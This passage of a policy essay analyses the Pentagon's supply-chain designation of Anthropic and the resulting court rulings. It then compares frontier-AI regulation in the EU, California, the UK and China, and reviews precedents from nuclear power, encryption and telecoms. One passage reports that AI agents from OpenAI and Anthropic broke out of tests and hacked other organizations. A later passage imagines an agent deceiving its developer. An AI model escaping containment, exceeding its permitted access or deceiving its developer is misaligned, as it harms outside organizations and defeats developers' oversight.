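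The government did not defend the ban on commercial activity with Anthropic, conceding that it had no basis in statute.

Two of Anthropic's constitutional claims succeeded. Lin found that officials had violated due process by acting before the company could see and answer the case against it. An earlier exchange could have cleared up the misunderstanding about remote access. She also found that they had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

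### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington court was less receptive from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI purchases during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces text in which the judges already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision.

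Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the final opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They disagreed with her on three points.

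The majority held that "manipulate", unlike "subvert", does not imply a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reason for doing so. Intent is the main difference between the cases, and it explains how each court could be right about its own statute.

However, this reading is very broad. The National Law Review points out that it could cover an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or push out an update. It would presumably also cover a developer that signed an "all lawful uses" clause but kept technical safeguards in its model. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

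Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security but still checked its claims against the record. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Under that approach, two incidents were enough to support a fear that Claude might refuse a task in wartime. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly claimed that a military operation would break its terms.

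Both incidents look weaker in Lin's account. In one, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed executive made a remark to a software vendor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

The majority's concern about unpredictability applies to every AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" when the judges heard the case in May. This concern could justify excluding OpenAI as easily as Anthropic, so it does not explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and not OpenAI.

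The court also deferred to Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. It accepted that the need for speed justified hearing Anthropic's objections afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

**Retaliation.** Both courts agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had taken serious action against it, but they disagreed about whether the speech caused the action. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy, had kept negotiating after Amodei's articles, and had acted only when the company rejected an essential clause. Lin saw the continued negotiations as a sign that officials were willing to make a deal quietly after a public punishment.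 She relied on the two social media posts, which attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, and on Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports each side on a different point. He offered to spare Anthropic if it signed, which suggests that the refusal mattered more than the publicity, as the D.C. Circuit's view of causation implies. But a signature would not have stopped a saboteur from poisoning a model, so the offer also suggests that the Pentagon was using the designation to bargain and did not really fear sabotage. Michael's memo makes it hard to accept that speech played no part. The courts were also judging different measures, because the D.C. case did not include Trump's ban or Hegseth's boycott, where the evidence of a wish to punish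 is strongest.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should take its meaning from them, so that it covers only deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

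### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider a panel's ruling. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the panel turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

A week later 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They included former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. According to MeriTalk, they argued that the Pentagon chose its conclusion first and found reasons afterwards. They also warned that a company cannot keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials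 Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA Director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs supporting the company.

The Pentagon had support too. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to let the ruling stand, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). This is awkward for Anthropic, because a company that calls its product dangerous can hardly object when a customer worries about who controls it. The administration filed its own opposition on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026).

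Full courts seldom grant such petitions. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably grant this one, because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

The panel's ruling stands in the meantime. It allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. The scope of the Pentagon's ban is unclear in practice. The law firm Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, and that the Pentagon had suggested limits on Claude that may go beyond the law. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely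 because they can't tell whether, for example, accounting software that runs on Claude counts as part of a defence contract.

### The buyer's principle and the seller's

The government's best argument is that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, because voters can remove a President but not Amodei. The D.C. Circuit likewise held that balancing the risks of AI in defence is a job for the President and his Secretary of War.

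Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that the company had sought any wider role in operations. Still, a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on calling the company for permission.

But the democratic argument gives the government a reason to buy elsewhere. It doesn't oblige a company to sell or make a company that refuses an enemy. The argument is stronger when there is no other supplier. In May, Michael described the Pentagon as having been "single-threaded" on Anthropic, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. This is consistent with Hegseth's boast about other vendors, because putting a new model on classified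 networks takes time. The Pentagon therefore had a fair claim to an orderly transition, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with one.

The seller's principle has limits too. A company that has let a military build its systems around a product should not withdraw it in the middle of an operation. The freedom to decline a sale also doesn't include a right to future contracts. The Pentagon could have satisfied both principles by ending its agreement with Anthropic and giving the work to OpenAI. Anthropic would have had little to complain about, even if it thought the decision foolish.

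### Losing a contract and being punished

The measures of February and March went further than that, to different degrees. One way to judge each measure is by whether it protected something the Pentagon was buying.

Ending the Pentagon's own use of Claude was clearly defensible on national security grounds. Excluding Claude from contractors' work for the Pentagon arguably was too, since a buyer can specify what goes into the things it pays for. Trump's ban is much harder to defend on these grounds because it also covered agencies with no role in national security, such as the housing finance regulator. Hegseth's boycott can't be defended on these grounds at all, because it would have stopped a military boot maker from using Claude to answer customer emails, which has no bearing on weapon safety.

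The D.C. Circuit doubted that the label itself did much harm, since Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion after the exclusion. It also reasoned that ending the contract on the same security grounds would have carried the same stigma. Lin gave little weight to Anthropic's growth after March because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Before the injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The court's comparison with ending the contract is also doubtful, because the Pentagon could have ended it over the disputed clause without finding that Anthropic endangered national security.

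It would also help to know how the Pentagon treats other companies that refuse the same clause. If it only declined to buy from all of them, the January instruction would be working as an ordinary condition of sale. A security designation for the one company that had argued its case in public looks more like punishment. No other company's refusal is available for comparison, and the designation may deter others from refusing.

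Anthropic kept some independence. It never accepted the clause, it criticized the government openly, and it won in one court. It could also afford a long legal fight, which a smaller developer might not survive. Trade associations told Lin that their members fear similar treatment. For a developer deciding whether to disagree with the Pentagon, the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more than Lin's, because an official who wants to exclude a supplier can use the law that does not require proof of a bad motive.

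The Pentagon's demand came from a purchasing policy, not a safety regulation, and no regulator was involved. Hegseth's powers came from the Defense Production Act and two supply-chain laws, none of which Congress wrote to make AI models safe. The case therefore does not support the claim that developers come under strategic pressure because of binding safety rules. Anthropic came under that pressure after it had sought defence work, much as Firm B might if it tried to stop writing targeting software. The bargaining that premise 5 attributes to regulators was here between a buyer and a seller, and the buyer's leverage was a threatened designation rather than a delayed approval.

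## Europe, the American states, the United Kingdom and China compared

The United States had no binding federal rules for frontier developers when the Pentagon pressured Anthropic. Other governments have such rules, and the largest developers answer to several governments. If regulation tends to draw companies into state security work, governments with binding rules should usually have more influence over companies' strategic decisions than those without them.

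### The European Union's rules and their limits

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere.

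Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private company, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* sets out. The exemption exists partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*.

The Act's military exemption depends on how a system is used. When an army adopts a civilian product, the military use is exempt, but a system sold for both civilian and military use has to comply. The exemption also mentions only "AI systems", while nearby paragraphs on research mention both systems and models. This suggests that a general-purpose model on the European market remains covered even if armies are among its customers, so a developer probably can't escape the Act by taking defence contracts.

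Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the Act's exemption conflicts with the case law of the EU's highest court. In 2020 the court held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity, and that the court can review national measures that impose duties on private companies in a field touching EU law. If that view prevails, a developer could perhaps ask EU judges to review a member state's attempt to conscript it. The Act itself would not help the developer, because a European version of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would be about military use, which the Act does not regulate.

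### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three, from weakest to strongest: demanding documents, running its own evaluations of a model, and requiring changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

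The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the officials do with the model. American officials cannot demand any of this under Trump's June order, which depends on the developer's consent.

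An intelligence agency would want the EU AI Office's powers. If deep access were enough to make a state use the models for strategy, as in a strong version of premise 4, one would expect the EU to do so. But the AI Office does not equip an army or break into foreign networks, and it draws its expertise from a panel of 60 scientists, while the NSA relies on its own operators. Member states do have armies and intelligence services, and the office could in principle pass findings to them. The Commission's rules on outside evaluators guard mainly against closeness to the industry. Officials must consider whether an expert has shared owners or recent contracts with a developer. Contracts with a defence ministry are not among the listed factors, though experts must also declare their interests.

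Premise 5, on bargaining, only partly applies to the office. A developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This resembles Anthropic's June deal with the Commerce Department, except that EU law limits what the commitments can cover. A promise to build targeting software would not reduce a systemic risk, so the office could not openly accept it as a settlement.

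However, the Commission has its own strategic aims. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has "Technological Sovereignty, Security and Democracy" in her title. An official with that brief might regulate a company more leniently if it built data centres in Europe. This would integrate regulation with industrial strategy, and the Act's exemption for defence would not prevent it.

Companies have ways to resist such pressure. A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. Companies have the least protection against interim measures, which the Commission can order in urgent cases and which can include keeping a model off the market. Officials need only find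 at first sight that the company broke the Act, and the permitted grounds include the broad term "public interest". Even so, Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the court can review every decision under the Act. By contrast, Commerce's order on Fable 5 stated no reasons and provided no route of appeal.

### The first European cases

The office has used its powers cautiously so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.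 Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Because the office questions Chinese and American companies under the same articles, it does not appear to be targeting one rival state.

In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organizations. The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far it reaches. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act begins to apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. That is a generous reading, but a court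 can settle whether it is correct because the law is published.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg says the probes could increase tensions with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

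This suggests that regulation could cause integration indirectly. A company facing a large European fine has good reason to ask the US government for help, and the government may want something in return. A foreign civilian regulator could then push the company towards the US government's strategy without intending to. The proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, if they go ahead, will be a first chance to see whether this happens.

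Virkkunen accepts premise 1, that the harms are matters of security. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she names cyberattacks as the main present risk and mentions biological weapons and terrorists as later ones. Europe therefore agrees with the United States about the problem but has assigned the work to a civilian office. That office may be too small for the job. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that its supervisory staff grow to at least 160 by 2030. An understaffed regulator might come to rely on national security agencies, as premise 2 predicts.

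### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first American state to pass a law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

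The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The law does not require a licence, and no official tests the model.

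Companies send their confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone could die or be seriously hurt. The definition is narrow. If an AI agent hacked another company without injuring anyone or causing a billion dollars of damage, the hack would probably count only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Companies might therefore not have to report to California the incidents that the EU is asking about.

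Under California's law, developers decide what to redact from their published documents to protect national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Leaving this decision to developers keeps officials from classifying a company's findings, but it also lets a company cite security to hide an embarrassing result. The law excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, so California, like the EU, avoids regulating military use.

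Two provisions could still connect companies to federal security agencies. State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records act. The officials must first seriously consider trade secrets and national security, but the provision does not limit what a federal agency may do with a report afterwards. The NSA could therefore learn about a model's dangerous abilities from reports that the public cannot obtain.

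The other provision lets the emergency office accept federal incident reporting in place of its own. A company could meet California's reporting requirement by following a federal law, regulation or even guidance document, if the federal standards were at least roughly as strict as the state's. If California recognized the reporting system that Emil Michael is building, companies could meet a civilian safety duty by reporting to the Pentagon. California would have to choose to recognize it, and could reverse that decision if the federal standards weakened.

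New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will oversee them. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315. States do not conduct foreign policy or run foreign intelligence services, so a state regulator has little strategic work to offer a company. Bills in Congress would also override many state rules.

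### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. The government relies on the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of its science and technology department and tests models with the developers' agreement. The institute cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

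The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They also said it would work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and form a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. On the day the new name was announced, Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the government that covers public services as well as safety.

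The institute's safety testing was linked to security work before the new name. The institute grew out of a government task force whose advisory board in 2023 included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Officials who wanted to know whether a model could help hackers turned to hacking experts, much as premise 2 predicts, and they did so without any binding rule.

These links have not visibly given the British government control over developers' decisions. A company that stopped sharing its models would lose a respected tester and some goodwill. Britain is a much smaller customer than the Pentagon. The parent companies of the leading developers are American, so Washington can cut off British users, as it did with Fable 5.

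### China

China has had binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public in the mainland since August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and register their algorithms, and their output must respect "core socialist values". The rules don't cover technology that a company develops without offering it to the public, so a system built only for the army would seem to fall outside them. In this narrow respect they resemble the European exemption.

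The state also directs companies in ways largely unrelated to these rules. Officials influence who gets computing power, state bodies are important customers, and the party can give guidance that no company would publicly reject. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. According to press reports from early 2025, officials advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, and some employees of DeepSeek, a leading developer, had to hand in their passports. These reports rely on unnamed sources, but such restrictions would closely match Cheng and Katzke's "limits on researchers' travel".

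Evidence of Chinese AI companies' military links varies in quality. Reuters reported in 2025 that procurement notices from the Chinese armed forces named DeepSeek's models. The notices are good evidence that the military wants to use the models but weak evidence that DeepSeek is helping it, because the company publishes its model weights and anyone can download them without asking. In June 2025 a senior American official made a more serious charge, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, but the official was anonymous and worked for a rival government. A year later, the Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI companies were deeply involved in military work.

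### Placing the cases

The table compares how far each government's strategic aims determine developers' decisions. A company can appear in more than one cell because it may deal with several governments. Anthropic, for instance, deals with the US federal government, California, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

| | Lower integration | Higher integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules for frontier developers** | European Union, California | China |
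| **No such rules** | United Kingdom | United States (federal government) |

The earlier sections give the answers to the five questions for the federal government. For the others, the answers look like this:

| Question | European Union | California | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on permitted uses? | The developer, within general law | The developer, within general law | The developer, within general law | The developer, within content rules and party guidance |
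| Who decides on release? | The developer, but the Commission can order a withdrawal | The developer, once it publishes its report | The developer | The developer, after a state assessment of public services |
| Who decides who gets the model? | The developer, unless the Commission restricts the European market | The developer | The developer, subject to American export decisions | The developer, unless officials intervene |
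| What must it tell the state and the public? | Documents and incidents to the Commission, a training summary to the public | Incidents and internal risks to the state, a framework and model reports to the public | Only what it agrees to share | Assessments and algorithm details to the state |
| Can it disagree openly? | Yes, and it can go to court | Yes, and it can go to court | Yes | Hardly |

China is the hardest case to place. The evidence would not justify the right-hand column if integration meant only military work, but the definition is wider, and for China the most important question is whether developers can openly disagree with the state. There are no public refusals to observe, so the placement rests more on what the state could demand than on proof of what it has demanded.

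The EU's place describes only the Commission, not the member states. Mistral, a French developer, is subject to the AI Act and has a framework agreement with France's armed forces ministry. The agreement is a purchase, and nothing suggests that the AI Act led to it, but it shows that a European developer can be close to a country's armed forces while a civilian office in Brussels regulates it. Britain could arguably be placed nearer the middle because of the institute's ties to security agencies, although such ties count as integration only when they change a developer's decisions.

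### What follows from the comparison

All four cells have an entry, so this small group shows no simple association between binding rules and integration. The American developers allow a closer comparison, because the same company deals with several governments and has the same models in each case. Anthropic's relations with Washington and Brussels are very different, probably because Washington has a vast military, powerful intelligence agencies and legal control over the company's headquarters. Differences in capability cannot explain the contrast.

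Unlike the EU, California is the home regulator of several leading developers and has direct power over them, yet it shows no more sign of drawing them into national security strategy. Neither California's regulator nor the EU's has a security mission. This suggests that a regulator's other responsibilities matter more than whether its rules are binding, but two cases are not enough to establish that.

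There are further reasons for caution. The California law has been in force for less than a year, and the EU's enforcement powers for about four months. Integration might develop slowly, as officials and companies get used to each other. Most frontier developers are American, so the EU and Britain mainly deal with companies that another government can command, and might treat their own companies differently. In China, one party controls the regulator, the army and much of the economy. Its leverage over companies long predates the 2023 rules, and it would probably have a strong hold on AI developers even without them.

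The comparison is still evidence against two sweeping claims. The first is that binding rules are enough to turn developers into instruments of national security strategy, which has not happened so far in the EU or California. The second is that companies stay independent as long as nobody regulates them, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

The comparison does not rule out a weaker version of the six-premise argument, in which binding rules increase integration when the government also has frontier developers at home and strong security agencies that want their models. China meets these conditions, but any effect of its rules can't be distinguished from the effect of its political system. A binding American law would be a much better test because it would show whether a civilian regulator in the same government as the Pentagon and the NSA stayed as separate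 from them as the AI Office has been from Europe's armies.

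## Precedents: nuclear power, cryptography, telephone networks and satellite images

An American AI regulator would be part of the same government as the Pentagon and the NSA, as were the regulators of older technologies that both civilians and security agencies wanted. The rules for nuclear power, encryption, telephone networks and satellite images differed widely, and so did their effects on companies.

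### Nuclear power

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made it the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could produce it. A company could run such a plant only as the AEC's contractor, under frequent inspection. Civilian benefits came second to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". If Army and Navy representatives disagreed with the AEC, they could appeal through their secretaries to the President.

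The Act also controlled information. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an early version of the bill called for releasing it "with the utmost liberality". The final law instead created a category of "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. Such information is often called "born secret" because it is secret from the start, even if no official has seen it.

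Congress ended the monopoly in 1954, mainly because of foreign rivals. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker 2000) finds that the United States had no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian reactors first and win over countries short of power. *Atomic Energy Acts* adds that the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 had made extreme secrecy obsolete.

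The 1954 Act let private companies build and run reactors under licence. The AEC was now responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Much information remained secret by default. The definition of restricted data in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) still includes data on the use of nuclear material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it.

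In Walker's account, industry put pressure on the AEC, rather than the AEC using its licences to pull electricity companies into weapons work. The AEC needed private investment and the companies were hesitant, so it offered them free research and waived its fuel charges for seven years. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped to insure reactors against accidents. Congress agreed in 1957 to provide $500 million of cover on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer.

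Safety suffered more than the companies' independence. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they did not have enough information to call it safe. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC granted a conditional permit by three votes to one and refused to give the governor of Michigan the advisers' report.

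Fifteen years later the AEC tried to hide a more serious problem. Small-scale experiments in 1970 and 1971 simulated a reactor losing its cooling water, and about 90% of the emergency coolant escaped through the break before reaching the core. The test core was 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. But according to a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, the AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The AEC feared delaying new reactors and losing support for its favourite research project.

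Congressional staff had considered a separate safety agency after the Detroit case but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for a body that only regulated. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the AEC could not keep both jobs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. Congress divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a research and development agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The research and development agency took over the weapons work.

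These histories come from the NRC and its historians, who have some reason to view the separation favorably. The separation has also needed defending since. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, up to President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 2025. That order directs the NRC to consider the national security benefits of nuclear power in licensing decisions. A President can therefore reintroduce strategic aims to a regulator without merging it with another agency.

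The comparison between nuclear power and AI fails in two important ways. First, the government had built the nuclear industry during the war and could own all the nuclear material, whereas private companies built frontier AI and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Second, a power reactor is a different product from a bomb, but the same AI model can answer a shop's emails and attack a network. Separate agencies for regulation and military use would therefore still want access to the same model.

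### Cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government treated most strong encryption as a munition, and a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The State Department relied on advice from the NSA, which reads foreign communications and so had an interest in foreigners using weak encryption.

In practice, companies could usually export products with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities and a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in under four hours with a network of ordinary computers. Netscape offered a version of its early web browser with strong encryption to Americans and one with weaker encryption to everyone else.

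In 1996 the software company Lotus compromised by giving the foreign version of its Notes program 64-bit keys but supplying 24 of the bits in a form that the NSA could read. The NSA then had to try at most 2^40 keys, about 17 million times fewer than the 2^64 that other attackers might have to try. This is an example of premise 5, because an export licence had given officials a way to influence the design of a commercial product for the benefit of an intelligence agency.

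The Clinton administration tried a gentler method with the Clipper chip, announced in 1993. The NSA designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls and kept its algorithm secret. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and officials with legal authority to wiretap a call could obtain both halves. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government hoped to create a market by buying telephones that contained it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could get the encryption without giving officials a usable key. Few customers wanted a telephone with a government key anyway, and the scheme failed.

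Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. In 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The change gave Bernstein much of what he wanted, but the case left no binding appellate precedent.

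The United States loosened its export rules for encryption in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls. At first Commerce let a company export 56-bit keys for up to two years if it committed to building products with a way for officials to recover the keys. In January 2000 Commerce dropped this approach and let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to a few countries under sanctions.

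Foreign competition probably explains most of the change. Companies in many countries sold strong encryption by the late 1990s, so the controls cost American firms sales without keeping the technology from foreigners. The courts and the growth of online shopping added pressure, and it is hard to say how far the government would have relaxed the controls without them.

A competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description, while training a frontier model requires a large amount of expensive computing power. Foreign substitutes may therefore appear more slowly for AI than they did for encryption, although developers that publish their models' weights shorten the delay. Officials wanted companies to sell weaker encryption, but they want the strongest AI models for their own use. A court that protects source code because people can read it may not protect model weights,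 which consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read.

### Telephone and internet companies

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to build networks on which they can carry out lawful wiretaps. Digital switching had made wiretaps harder, and the FBI worried about losing them. The Act bars law enforcement agencies from dictating a particular network design, and a company need not decrypt a call unless it supplied the encryption and has the key. Congress also authorized $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment.

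The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers to build networks that police and intelligence agencies can wiretap with legal authorization. It applies to all carriers but leaves most business decisions to them, including their choice of customers, prices and technology. Civilian regulators at the Federal Communications Commission are responsible for settling disputes over technical standards. The Act also created a security risk, because built-in access can attract spies. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into several American carriers and reportedly reached some of their wiretap systems.

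In 2007 Congress let the government secretly order communications companies to help collect the messages of people believed to be abroad, without individual warrants. Yahoo refused and argued before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, that the orders violated its users' constitutional rights. It lost in April 2008. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 for each day Yahoo continued to refuse, and Yahoo complied while its appeal was pending. It lost the appeal that August.

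Judicial review gave Yahoo a hearing but did little to help it disagree openly. In January 2009 the appeals court published a redacted opinion that did not name the company, and the government let Yahoo identify itself only in 2013, after the leaks by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. For about five years, Yahoo's users could not tell that it had resisted, and other companies could not openly cite its example or join it.

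Some telephone companies cooperated under less pressure, and not because of formal regulation. After the September 2001 attacks, they helped the NSA intercept communications without court orders. When customers sued, Congress passed a law in 2008 that protected the companies from liability.

The state mainly wanted what passed through these networks, whereas it wants AI models for the work they can do. AI developers also hold their users' conversations, so orders like the ones Yahoo received may be a closer precedent for demands for chat records than for demands for the models. A telephone company needs local wires and masts to serve a country, while an AI developer can serve it from data centres elsewhere.

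### Satellite images

A 1992 law made it easier for private companies to sell satellite images under licences from the Commerce Department. Under a 1994 presidential directive, the government could tell a licensed company to stop collecting or selling images of an area when national security required it. Officials are not known to have formally used this power, which became known as shutter control.

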